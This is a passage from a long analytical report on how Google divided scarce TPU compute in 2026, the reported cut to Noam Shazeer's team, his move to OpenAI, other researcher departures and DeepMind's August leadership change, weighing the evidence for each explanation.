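Engineers at DeepMind told Nolan a similar story. Three of them blamed the delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model on the company's failure to put coding first. One traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Anthropic and OpenAI were then building coding agents, whose technology later became the basis for products that organise files or draft documents. The engineer said that months pass before a company notices such a gap, and that catching up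 "also becomes political". A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve in coding and agents.

The problem was easy to miss at first because Gemini 3 overtook its competitors in November 2025, and rivals' new models pulled ahead again only afterwards. Decisions about compute take a long time to affect a released model, so Gemini 3's good results were weak evidence that Google was dividing its chips well.

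A shortage of chips can't fully explain why Google trailed Anthropic in coding. Anthropic rented some of its computing power from Google, which almost certainly had far more chips in total. How much computing power DeepMind had for Gemini is not public, but the evidence suggests that Google's leaders had enough to do more on coding and chose to use it for other things. That choice mattered more during the shortage because they could not easily supply coding as well.

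By May 2026 they had changed course, and Vinyals said that the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash focused mainly on coding. Google had so little spare capacity that any extra chips for coding had to come largely from other uses, and research teams such as Shazeer's were competing for what remained.

### Whether Google should sell its chips

Kurian argued for selling TPUs in his interview with Stratechery. He said the revenue helps pay for Google's research, and that larger orders get better terms from suppliers, which lowers the cost of the chips Google keeps. He also said that demand for chatbots drops at night, so a company that made TPUs only for itself would leave some idle for part of the day, whereas Google can rent them out.

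He also sees Google as a platform business that earns money from several layers of technology. When Anthropic wins a customer from Gemini, Google may still be paid for the chips that run Claude. Some laboratories also buy Google's security products. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the chip business could eventually be worth more than Google Cloud, according to Fortune's *Google rolls out latest custom AI chips* (2026).

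On 29 April 2026 Pichai said that Google would start delivering TPUs to selected customers' own data centres, as quoted in Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). The joint venture with Blackstone, an investment company, was another way to reach outside customers. Kurian said that such sales bring in cash without Google having to pay for all the surrounding infrastructure. He called it "overly simplistic" to think that giving compute to one part of the company always means taking it from another.

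Over several years he could be right. If Google sells a share s of its TPUs, its own teams end up with as many as they would have had without the sales only if total production rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

A share of 20% requires production to be 25% higher than it would otherwise have been, and a share of 50% requires it to double. Larger orders and income from sales might raise production that much in time, but they could do little in the spring of 2026, when wafers and memory were scarce. Kurian's point about idle hours is also limited. Renting out chips overnight takes little computing time from researchers, but a customer that reserves them for several years has them during the day too.

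Kan and colleagues object mainly to the length of the contracts. They argue that Google sold enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's strongest competitors with no way to return it to DeepMind. They say Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, also make money from spare capacity but can take it back for their researchers. This is a strong argument if research needs are hard to predict, because a laboratory that discovers a promising idea, or finds that it has neglected coding, needs chips within weeks. But a customer building its own models will pay less for capacity it might lose at short notice, or will go elsewhere.

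The same article shows why Google's management would find the sales hard to refuse. It estimates that Gemini was bringing in revenue at a rate of $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 Google Cloud will earn more than $73 billion a year from outside AI customers and another $120 billion from selling TPU systems. The firm that made these forecasts sells forecasts commercially. The Gemini estimate also leaves out much of the model's value to Google, which uses it in its search engine and other products that earn their own revenue.

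Pichai has said that Google's leaders allocate compute so that DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". That gives Gemini a strong claim on the chips, but it doesn't determine how much compute goes to the next release and how much to research that may produce results later. In July 2026 he told analysts that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs for training and for its consumer and business products. A source told Cai that Google Cloud's senior leaders expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion, part of DeepMind's change of leadership in August, to reduce the tension between the two units over chips.

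## The compute cut and the departure, June 2026

Shazeer announced his move on X on Wednesday 17 June 2026. "I'm excited to share that I'll be joining OpenAI," he wrote, as Moyo reported in *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of his Google colleagues and what they had built together. He gave no reason for leaving and did not mention computing power.

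Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since the company began. "Only took 10 years," he added. Google thanked Shazeer in a short statement. The Standard called the departure a surprise and said it was unclear when he would leave.

Altman's reply suggests that OpenAI was interested in Shazeer long before any dispute over chips. The date negotiations began is not public, so Shazeer may have started talking to OpenAI before or after Google cut his team's compute.

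Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, publicly welcomed Shazeer as head of architecture research and praised his work on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models and efficient decoding, according to *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (虎嗅网, 2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI* (Chang, 2026) described the role more loosely as research into model-building methods.

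Shazeer's job at OpenAI is similar to his work at Google. Kavukcuoglu had said a month earlier that Shazeer focused on model design as one of Gemini's leaders. At Google he also shared responsibility for a product with release dates, while his title at OpenAI covers only research. How much compute OpenAI promised him is not public.

### The first report of the cut

Commentators at first had little information about why Shazeer left. On 18 June 虎嗅网 blamed his departure on Google's layers of management and its months of internal reviews for new chatbots. The claim about the cut in computing power appeared a week after the announcement, in an article about other people.

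On 24 June Bloomberg reported that Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two important contributors to Gemini, were planning to leave for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Two more Gemini researchers are leaving Google for Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's article is paywalled, but 智东西 (Zhidx) published a detailed summary in Chinese the next day, *曝谷歌再失两员大将，Gemini核心AI研究员要跳槽Anthropic* (2026).

According to the summary, two people with knowledge of the matter said that shortly before Shazeer announced his plans, Google had reassigned the computing power of one of his projects to a Google DeepMind team in London. The aim was to improve collaboration between teams and streamline pre-training. The Chinese word for "streamline", 精简, can mean either simplify or trim, so Google may have wanted fewer pre-training projects or only a simpler way to run them.

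The claim about the cut almost certainly comes from Bloomberg. 智东西 does not name Bloomberg beside the claim, but it credits Bloomberg at the start of the article and lists Bloomberg, LinkedIn and X as its sources at the end. The claim cites two anonymous insiders, who are unlikely to be found on LinkedIn or X. The article makes at least one mistake, dating Shazeer's post to 19 June when Moyo had quoted it in Johannesburg on the morning of 18 June.

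According to the same summary, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was confident of its position in the market for AI talent, and pointed to remarks Hassabis had made that week at an event in Cannes. Hassabis had said that people were moving between all the leading laboratories, that Google had won a good share of the best, and that its research team was the largest and broadest of any. The spokesperson's reply addressed the loss of staff and neither confirmed nor denied the cut. The Next Web wrote that Google did not comment, which probably refers to the two planned departures.

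The Next Web drew on the same Bloomberg report but did not repeat the claim about Shazeer's project. It gave a different explanation, pointing to the queue for chips and Google's sales to outside customers. Bloomberg's two sources said one team inside DeepMind gained the computing power another had lost, which could have happened even if Google had sold no chips to Anthropic.

The June report is fairly good evidence about a private decision. It appeared within weeks of the event, cited two people, and was specific about where the compute went and why. The reason they gave was flattering to Google, so at least one of them had probably heard management's explanation. The main weakness is that readers can't tell how close either person was to the decision, or whether both learned of it in the same way.

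### How the claim changed by October

In *裁员三分之一！谷歌投降了？*, an article of 14 August, 城北徐公 (2026) stated that Shazeer had gone to OpenAI because Google had forcibly reassigned his project's core computing power to the London team. The writer, who uses a pen name, gave no source. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised in June, had not mentioned force. They had said the cut came shortly before the announcement, but had not called it the cause. In the headline, the writer asks whether Google is laying off a third of its staff and has surrendered, but in the text calls the layoff story a rumour. The article is poor evidence for anything beyond the June report.

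Four days earlier, Nolan had described the departures at length, drawing on three current DeepMind employees and one former employee, but had not mentioned the cut. The omission is little evidence for or against the cut, because only a few dozen people may have known that one project's chips were reassigned.

In October 2026, Clark, Woo and colleagues reported in The Wall Street Journal on a note, attributed to Shazeer, telling one of his teams that it had lost computing power to another project. Until then, the claim had depended only on what unnamed people said about Shazeer's work.

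| | Bloomberg in June, as summarised by 智东西 | Wall Street Journal in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who lost compute | A project that Shazeer ran | One of Shazeer's teams |
| Who received it | A Google DeepMind team in London | Another project |
| When | Shortly before he announced his move | Shortly before he left |
| Basis | Two unnamed people | A note from Shazeer to the team |

The two accounts are consistent enough that they probably describe the same decision. There is no published evidence that Google cut computing power for two of his teams in the same few weeks, though it is possible.

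The two reports may not be independent, however. Bloomberg's two sources in June could have read Shazeer's note to the team, or spoken to someone who had, in which case both reports would come from one message. That message would still be good evidence that a cut took place, since Shazeer had little reason to invent one when the team could see how many chips it had. It would be weaker evidence about Google's reasons, which he might have described differently from the people who made the decision.

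### What is still missing

The size of the cut is not public. The June summary refers to the compute that the project used, which suggests that Google reassigned all of it. The Journal reported a reduction, which could also describe a partial cut. The difference matters because a total cut would have stopped the project, while a partial one could have only slowed it.

It is also unclear whether the change was permanent, or whether Shazeer's team expected to get its chips back in the autumn. The research pause of 2024 would be a precedent for a temporary reassignment.

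The project's purpose is also not public. Shazeer's main responsibility was model design, and Google reportedly said the cut was meant to streamline pre-training, so the project probably involved either architecture research or pre-training a model. It could have been a rival to the next Gemini model or a set of experiments meant to improve it.

No published account names the person who decided on the cut. A transfer between two DeepMind teams might not have needed Pichai's approval, but Kavukcuoglu, who reportedly ran model development, would normally have had a say. Shazeer, himself a co-lead of Gemini, may have argued against the change, accepted it or helped plan it.

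More is known about his view of merging teams in general. In the conversation Google recorded in May, he said that one unified team was much better than several small, fragmented ones. He could still have thought that Google had merged the wrong things or put the wrong people in charge of the result. But any manager would have to tell a team that it had lost computing power, so the note alone does not show that he objected.

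DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power had been shifting for months from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, which Google disputed. If the June report is right, compute was moving toward London at the same time. 城北徐公 treats the transfer as part of a commercial turn that pushed DeepMind's scientists to the margins, but that is hard to reconcile with a DeepMind team in London receiving the chips.

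The London office was also losing people. Pritzel, one of the two researchers in Bloomberg's article of 24 June, was based there and worked on pre-training, which Google was reportedly concentrating in London. It is not publicly known whether he belonged to the team that received the compute.

### What consolidating pre-training means

A pre-training run takes a lot of work besides finding the chips. A team has to collect and filter the training data, decide how to split text into tokens, choose the model's design and settings, and write software that keeps thousands of chips working in step. It then has to monitor the run for weeks or months in case something goes wrong. Two teams that prepare separate models duplicate most of this work.

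A company can consolidate this work to different degrees. It can cancel one of two planned full-size runs and give all the chips to the other. More mildly, it can put one team in charge of the experiments that prepare for a run and let that team decide which tests to carry out. Or it can leave the teams as they are and make them share data and software. The decision changes whose jobs run on the chips, but the chips can stay where they are because researchers use the data centres remotely.

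Google had been moving in this direction since it merged its two laboratories in 2023. A year later, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that teams building models in Google Research would also move into Google DeepMind. He listed "smarter compute allocation" among the benefits of unifying the company's machine-learning infrastructure. He also argued that concentrating the compute-intensive work would simplify development, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*.

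By June 2026 this work had been in one unit for about two years, and Google was reportedly still trying to streamline it. Putting everyone under the same management had evidently not produced a single pre-training effort. The disagreements among project leaders that Cai reported may be one reason separate efforts survived.

Google was also under pressure to release new Gemini models. In May it had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June, but it missed that date and another in mid-July, Nolan reported. Brin had been urging key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini, two people told Cai. By early August, Google said it had begun training Gemini 4. Google may have used the chips from Shazeer's project for one of these models, but no published report links them.

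### One large run or two rival ones

Consolidation would reduce duplicated work, but its larger benefit would be a bigger training run. The two hypothetical designs compared earlier show how much this could help. A has the lower loss in small training runs and B in large ones. Suppose one team believes in A and another in B, and the company has enough computing power for either a run of 10²⁶ operations for each team or a single run of twice that size.

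| Final loss (lower is better) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate run of 10²⁶ operations | 2.07 | 1.98 |
| Pooled run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations | 2.03 | 1.94 |

Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 2% for either design, so pooling would always be the right choice if A and B were equally good. Here B is better by more than 4%, so A with the pooled compute does worse than B with half of it. If the company keeps the runs separate, it can release the better model, which has a loss of 1.98. If it pools the compute and picks a design by coin toss, it gets a loss of 2.03 or 1.94, which averages about 1.98. In this example, pooling on a guess gains nothing on average and adds the risk of choosing the worse design.

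The company's best plan is to compare the designs in small training runs, then put nearly all its compute into the better one. At 10²⁴ operations, B is already clearly ahead of A. Training both at that size uses 2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the total, and leaves enough for a pooled run with B that still reaches about 1.94.

The example makes testing look more useful than it would be in practice. A laboratory has dozens of ideas to compare, and many tests fail or give unclear results. The gap between two serious designs is also often smaller than 4%, so a wrong choice does less harm and pooling is more attractive. But the quality of a pooled run still depends on the tests used to choose its design.

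Whether the cut was sensible depends on missing facts about Shazeer's project. The decision would be easy to defend as the usual kind of consolidation if Google moved chips from a second full-size model to the first. But if the chips came from experiments meant to guide the design of the next large model, Google gained a little extra compute for one run and lost information that could have improved that run or the next.

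There is also an organisational argument for having one team. A single team can set common rules for testing ideas and settle which design is better, while two teams testing under different conditions can each keep believing in their own. 城北徐公 argues that Google had to centralise because a long chain of decisions would have been slow suicide in such a competitive market. The wording is exaggerated, but Google's delays in coding partly support the point.

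However, a company with only one pre-training effort has no fallback if it goes wrong. A fault in the data or an unstable design can delay its only large model by months, whereas a second team might have avoided the mistake. Rival teams also have a reason to look for weaknesses in each other's results. A second effort can be worth running as insurance even if its model is never released, but this is hard to justify when chips are scarce and the main model is late.

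The value of separate work also depends on how far ahead a company looks. If Google judges its teams by the next Gemini release, a project that might improve the model after that will usually get lower priority. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind had become more tightly organised around improving Gemini and making money from it. Some researchers thought this was displacing the open-ended, long-term science that had drawn academics to the laboratory.

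### What the research team loses

A team that loses some of its chips can run fewer experiments, and delays to the rest can be just as damaging. Developers must settle a major model's design before its training run starts. If an experiment due to finish two weeks before that date takes twice as long, its result may come too late to use. The idea then has to wait for the next major model, by which time a competitor may have published it or the rest of the design may have changed.

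A sudden cut can also waste work already done, so stopping several large tests halfway is more wasteful than never starting them. If the team loses its chips after training a new design but before training the standard model it needs for comparison, the result is of little use. The team can save the unfinished model and continue later, but only if it gets enough chips back, and by then the standard model may be out of date.

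The team may also be unable to defend its ideas, because without a large test neither it nor its critics can show whether a promising design works. Management may then treat the lack of results as a reason to give the project even less compute next time. Meanwhile, the team that received the chips can point to a working large model, even if the untested design would have been better.

The harm from the cut depends partly on what moved with the chips. If the London team also took over the experiments, Google kept most of the benefit and Shazeer's group mainly lost control of the work. Moving the researchers too would have preserved more, because much of what a team knows is never written down, such as which settings made a run unstable or which promising design failed at ten times the size. Neither account mentions a transfer of people or experiments.

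Researchers left without chips can join the main project, wait or look for another employer. In June 2026 they had good prospects elsewhere. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observed that companies were placing extraordinary value on the few people who know how to direct AI research, and that one major departure can set off others. A company that moves compute away from such a person's team may therefore risk losing that person to a competitor, along with years of knowledge about what works. It can reassign the chips within weeks, but a senior researcher is much harder to get back.

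## How far the cut explains the exit

Shazeer left soon after the cut, and by October some writers were treating it as his reason. Clark and colleagues wrote that even the $2.7 billion deal had not ensured that he got the computing resources he wanted. They then described his note to the team and said he left for OpenAI "shortly thereafter". Readers may infer a cause from this wording, but it gives only the order of events. 量子位's *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese article about the same competition for chips, went further, attributing his exit to a lack of compute and describing him as forced to move. It credited foreign media for the news about his team but cited no source for his motives.

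In a television interview, Julia Love of Bloomberg, who broke the June story, did not say that the cut made Shazeer leave. She said the computing power had gone to "a larger pre-training team in London". It seemed to be an attempt to boost collaboration, she said, "but we're still piecing it together".

### The case for the cut as the cause

With fewer chips, Shazeer's team could run fewer large tests. Gemini's leaders used experimental results to choose changes to the model, so his ideas would have had less chance of reaching the next version. Colleagues would also have seen that one of Gemini's leaders could not protect his own team's share of chips. He accepted OpenAI's offer of a job leading architecture research.

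The cut almost certainly affected the team's experiments, but its effect on Shazeer's work as a whole is less certain. Both reports say the loss affected one of his teams or projects, so he had others. If he had four equal teams and one lost all its chips, he would have kept three quarters of his compute. But if that team ran all his large tests, he would have lost the most important part.

Even with fewer chips for his own teams, Shazeer could influence the next model as a co-lead by arguing for a design that another team would test, and the London team may have taken over some of his experiments. Love's word "larger" weakly suggests that his project was also a pre-training effort, though she may only have meant that the London team was big. If it was a pre-training effort, he may have lost the chance to build a model his own way, which would probably matter more to him than a delay to a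 few tests.

Some general evidence supports the idea that the cut lowered his standing. Love said that compute "can be very political within Google", and the former employees who spoke to Bloomberg in May said chips came with favoured projects. Shazeer's view of the transfer is not public. He may have seen it as a slight, or as a sensible merger that happened to take away his team's chips.

Even if Shazeer resented the cut, he also needed a reason to choose OpenAI. Other departures from Google give mixed evidence on how much compute matters in such decisions. Andrew Dai left after concluding that he would never get enough compute for his idea, while Anna Goldie left even though Google had offered her more. Both founded companies, where they could decide how to use the chips they could afford. Shazeer joined another large laboratory, where research also competes with serving and product work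 for compute. If compute was his main reason, he must have expected a larger or more secure share there.

### How much the timing proves

Shazeer may have left because of the cut. He may also have been talking to OpenAI before the cut, in which case it did not start his move. Or a loss of confidence may have led to both events. If Google's managers doubted his project, or he doubted their plans, that could have led them to move the chips and him to look elsewhere. No published report says that this happened.

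An example with invented probabilities shows how much the timing of the cut can strengthen the case that it explains the exit. Suppose a reader who has not yet heard of the cut thinks there is a 20% chance that losing compute drove Shazeer out, a 10% chance that a loss of confidence led to both a cut and his exit, and a 70% chance that he left for unrelated reasons. Under the first two explanations, a cut shortly before the exit is certain. Under the third, it is a coincidence whose probability depends on how often Google moves chips away from teams like his. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, multiplies each starting figure by the chance of such a cut under that explanation, then rescales the results to total 100%.

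| Explanation | Before hearing of the cut | After, if a coincidental cut has a 10% chance | After, if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing compute drove him out | 20% | 54% | 31% |
| Lost confidence led to both | 10% | 27% | 15% |
| Unrelated reasons | 70% | 19% | 54% |

The timing is strong evidence against a coincidence if such cuts are rare, but if they are common, unrelated reasons remain the most likely explanation for Shazeer's exit. Google was short of chips in the spring of 2026 and was trying to merge its pre-training work, so many teams may have lost compute. The news gives little idea of how many, because reporters look closely at a famous researcher's last weeks before quitting and rarely hear about a cut to a team whose leader stays.

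The first explanation is about twice as likely as the second, no matter how common cuts are. The timing doesn't help tell them apart, because a cut would be followed by an exit under either explanation.

Shazeer also may not have had time to arrange the move after the cut. OpenAI had a title ready for him when he announced the move, and according to 虎嗅网, the company had clearly prepared for the day. Senior appointments can take months to negotiate, and the cut came only weeks earlier, so the talks may have begun before it. But OpenAI had wanted him for years and could have acted within days.

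Even if Shazeer's talks with OpenAI began before the cut, it could still have contributed to his exit. People often negotiate with another employer before they have decided to leave, and a setback at work can persuade them to go. The cut might then explain why Shazeer left in June rather than in the autumn, while other factors explain why he was ready to leave.

### Equity and recruiters

Three current DeepMind employees and one former one gave Nolan other reasons for the wave of departures: rivals with plenty of cash were recruiting aggressively, engineers were frustrated at being behind, and many wanted shares in companies about to go public. Later in August, three current and two former employees gave similar reasons and added sinking morale, as Nolan reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Some people may have spoken for both articles. They were explaining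 the departures in general and are not quoted on what Shazeer wanted.

Shares in a company can be worth much more after it lists on a stock exchange, and they become easier to sell. OpenAI was months away from a planned listing, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley advising, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer*. Axios pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore offer more potential gain than competitors whose shares already trade. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* gives such equity as a likely reason for the June departures. One of Nolan's sources said, "There's a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs," meaning labs that have not yet had an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

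One engineer told Nolan that Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and that it had also raised pay earlier, while Meta was making aggressive offers.

Equity probably explains the choices of ordinary engineers better than Shazeer's, because the 2024 deal had reportedly made him very rich already. It could still have mattered to him, since rich people also negotiate over pay and OpenAI may have offered him a lot. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so wanting shares in a company that was about to do so can't explain why he picked OpenAI.

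Sam Altman's long interest in Shazeer helps explain that choice, because it probably meant a good role and plenty of attention. But Altman says he also wanted Shazeer in 2024, when Shazeer returned to Google, so something else must have changed by June 2026. The cut, the approaching share listing and Gemini's position are all possible causes.

### A late model and tired staff

Half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees described poor morale to Axios in July. "We're behind," one said of Google's models. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time, feeling the need to catch up, and said constant crunch time burns people out.

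These complaints only partly fit the timing of Shazeer's move. Gemini 3 had led the field as recently as November 2025, and when he announced his move, Google could still have met its June target for Gemini 3.5 Pro. The missed deadlines that dominated the interviews in July and August came after he had decided to leave. As a co-lead, he would have known about problems with the model much earlier than the public, and perhaps saw the delay coming. But he shared responsibility for Gemini, so any frustration may have been partly with work he had led.

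Burnout is also possible, but nobody has said he suffered from it. His new job is narrower than his old one, which can be attractive, though he has not said he wanted a narrower one. Lilian Weng, a start-up co-founder who reportedly returned to OpenAI that summer, had said she wanted a more focused position, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

Some commentators blamed Google's culture instead. Kan and colleagues wrote in August that Google's problem was a bureaucratic, slow and timid organisation, not Shazeer or Jeff Dean. 虎嗅网 argued that Shazeer wanted to get technology to users quickly and that OpenAI suited him better because it released products faster. That fits his complaint in 2021, when Google would not release his chatbot to the public. It fits 2026 less well, because Google had since released several generations of Gemini and his new job at OpenAI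 was in architecture research. A slow organisation could still have frustrated him by taking months to decide which design to train.

Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is an even weaker explanation for Shazeer's move. It let the military use Gemini on classified networks, and several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. People who spoke to Axios said the agreement often came up in exit interviews. But OpenAI had signed a similar deal, so a researcher leaving Google over the agreement would have had little reason to go there.

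### The dispute over his forum posts

The Information reported in 2025 that Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the Gaza conflict and other subjects, and that Google had deleted some of his posts. In one, written that spring in reply to a post about supporting transgender and nonbinary colleagues, he said that he did not believe humans have a gender and that others had a right to their own beliefs.

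虎嗅网 links the dispute to his departure. It says that Google restricted his posting, and argues that the company's strict control of internal speech clashed with his personality. This is the article's own interpretation of his motives. Axios and Nolan don't mention the posts in their articles on why people were leaving DeepMind.

Shazeer stayed for more than a year after the spring of 2025, so the dispute probably did not trigger his exit. It could have made him less attached to Google, or made some colleagues less willing to support him when the company divided up its chips, but there is no published evidence of either.

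### The researchers who went to Anthropic

Three other prominent researchers left Google that month or were reportedly about to. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, announced on 19 June that he was going to Anthropic. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, the two Gemini researchers in Bloomberg's report of 24 June, had also worked on AlphaFold and followed him. No published account describes a compute cut for any of the three. When Love discussed all four departures on television, she mentioned a transfer of chips only for Shazeer's project.

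Adler played a key role in Gemini's coding work, which Google was by then treating as a priority, and Pritzel worked on pre-training in London. Computing power was therefore probably becoming easier to get in both areas, but Adler and Pritzel still chose to leave. If Pritzel was on the team that received the chips, the extra computing power did not keep him at Google.

Jumper planned to take time off before starting at Anthropic, according to Search Engine Journal, so he was evidently in no hurry to get access to new chips. Nolan cited a July report in the Financial Times that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 paper's original authors over the previous year, many of them to Gemini. By August, 13 of the 29 had left the company. A scientist can lose a project when colleagues are moved to other work, even if its share of the chips stays the same. Anthropic was also putting more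 effort into AI for science, which gave Jumper a reason to go there, and Adler and Pritzel may have wanted to keep working with him.

These cases show that Google could lose leading researchers without first cutting their compute. They don't show that the cut was unimportant to Shazeer, who worked on something else and went to a different company. Compute could also have mattered indirectly to the other three. According to Tech Brew, CNBC reported that Google's sales of chip time to laboratories such as Anthropic frustrated its own researchers by limiting their projects. Anyone who moved to Anthropic for that reason would probably have used some of Google's chips there.

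The wider figures also suggest that many people left for reasons unrelated to the cut to one team's computing power. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, found that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

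Google told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. This may be consistent with Zeki's figures, because the ratio of hires to departures can fall without more people leaving. If 100 people leave in each of two periods and the company hires 1,200 in the first and 200 in the second, the ratio falls from twelve to two. Zeki's figures show that DeepMind was hiring fewer people for each one who left, but they are weaker evidence that staff were rushing to leave.

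### Why the chips could go to London

The reported transfer of chips to London fits poorly with the engineers' account, which Google disputed, that influence was shifting to California. If California had simply been winning a contest between the two offices, the chips would have gone there instead.

The two accounts can both be true if London's researchers gained computing power but lost some of their say over how the company was run. Koray Kavukcuoglu was running DeepMind from day to day even before his promotion in August, according to The Information, and he worked in California. He could have given the London team more chips because it was the larger one, while keeping the important decisions for himself and his colleagues in Mountain View.

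This makes it harder to argue that Shazeer lost a struggle between California and London. The transfer is more consistent with an attempt to concentrate pre-training in one team, and Google's leaders could have taken chips from his team for that reason even if they still valued him highly.

### What would settle the question

Most of these explanations can be true together. Shazeer could have been frustrated with Gemini's progress, attracted by OpenAI's shares and flattered by Altman's interest, and then lost a team's computing power just as he was deciding whether to leave. The published evidence supports the view that the cut was one more reason to go and may have affected when he went, but it is too limited to show that he would have stayed if his team had kept its computing power.

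The most useful missing facts are dates. If Shazeer accepted OpenAI's offer before he learned of the cut, the cut can't have caused his decision. If the first serious talks came after he learned of it, the case that the cut led him to leave would be much stronger, particularly if he had turned down earlier approaches. It would also help to know when Google's managers first learned that he might leave, since they may have moved the chips because they expected to lose him.

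The full text of his note to the team might show whether he objected to the decision, although managers often support decisions in public that they opposed in private. Messages in which he tried to reverse it would be better evidence, as would the terms of his move. A written guarantee of computing power for his group at OpenAI would suggest that he made this a condition of joining, while a very large grant of shares with no such guarantee would point towards money. Google's records could show how many other teams lost chips that spring and how many of their leaders stayed.

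## Google's new leadership and the Gemini 4 models, August to December 2026

On 5 August 2026, seven weeks after Shazeer announced his move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI, the laboratory's head, Hassabis, handed its daily running to Kavukcuoglu. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals left the same day to start a company. Of the four technical leaders Gemini had in May, only Kavukcuoglu remained.

Pichai and Hassabis explained the new roles to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He took charge of Gemini's development, frontier AI research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company. A spokesperson told Cai that Hassabis would have few direct reports, according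 to *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

### One person with the final say

A week later, Cai reported that a Google spokesperson had told Reuters Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions. Those decisions presumably include large transfers of chips between teams. Pichai still divides computing power across the whole company, so Kavukcuoglu controls only how DeepMind uses its share.

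He had already overseen model development for more than a year, and Hassabis wrote in his memo that Gemini had been in good hands with him and the other leads "for a while". The main difference for a researcher who wants more chips may be that there are fewer people to ask. Before August, a team that lost compute could have asked Hassabis or another Gemini co-lead to intervene. Now the person responsible for the next Gemini release also decides how much to spend on research that may help only a later one.

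Senior leaders at Google Cloud hoped the appointment would ease their dispute with DeepMind over chips and also expected it to make Gemini more product-oriented, a source told Cai. The dispute might ease because Kavukcuoglu, who already worked closely with Cloud, found it easier to agree on priorities, or because DeepMind accepted a smaller share of the chips. Kan and colleagues took the second view, writing that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won the contest for compute. They inferred this from the change of leadership and gave no figures for chips moved to Cloud as a result.

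Three people told Cai that staff under some of the departing leaders had enjoyed unusual freedom to do research not directly related to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. At a meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu assured staff that their daily work would stay the same, and said that several nontechnical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. Some staff saw the move as another loss of independence, although it took no chips away from researchers.

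*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) described the overhaul as a transfer of power from London. Google had disputed a similar claim by DeepMind engineers. Kavukcuoglu does work in California, while Hassabis remains in London, and a source told Cai that some London leaders had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction. But Dean, who also left, had co-founded Google Brain, the American half of the merged laboratory. The overhaul therefore removed senior leaders from both halves and left more of the control with one man, Kavukcuoglu.

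### The founders who became customers

Google's announcement named only two of the people leaving, Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, who had built much of Google's early infrastructure together. Their company, Discovery Loop, also listed Vinyals and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain, as founders on its website. Constantin (2026) noted the difference in *Google DeepMind shakeup* and cited a Wired interview, according to which the idea for the company was only weeks old. The company had no staff or office yet.

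Google said the founders' departure and Hassabis's new role were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. That is possible, since Hassabis had reportedly been withdrawing from daily management for a year. Alphabet did not explain why both happened on the same day, and its shares fell 4%.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as profit. It plans to work on machine learning, science and engineering. Google is a founding investor, and Google Cloud will supply computing capacity. The two companies will also research machine-learning systems and infrastructure together.

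Dean, who once argued that Google should pool its chips in a single team, will now get chips from Google as an outside customer. Pichai has promised to honour commitments to customers, so Discovery Loop may be more likely to keep its chips than a research team inside Google, depending on its contract and whether it can pay.

Kan and colleagues described this as an established route out of DeepMind, in which researchers leave, raise billions from outside investors and Google's venture fund, and spend the money on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. If Discovery Loop does the same, it will not take TPUs away from Gemini directly, though Nvidia chips also need scarce electricity and data-centre space. The arrangement gives Google a stake in the founders' future work and some revenue. No similar arrangement is known for Shazeer's move to OpenAI.

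### The missing model and a forecast of zero

Google's flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was two months late when the leadership changed. Two people told Cai that internal tests had shown the model still trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

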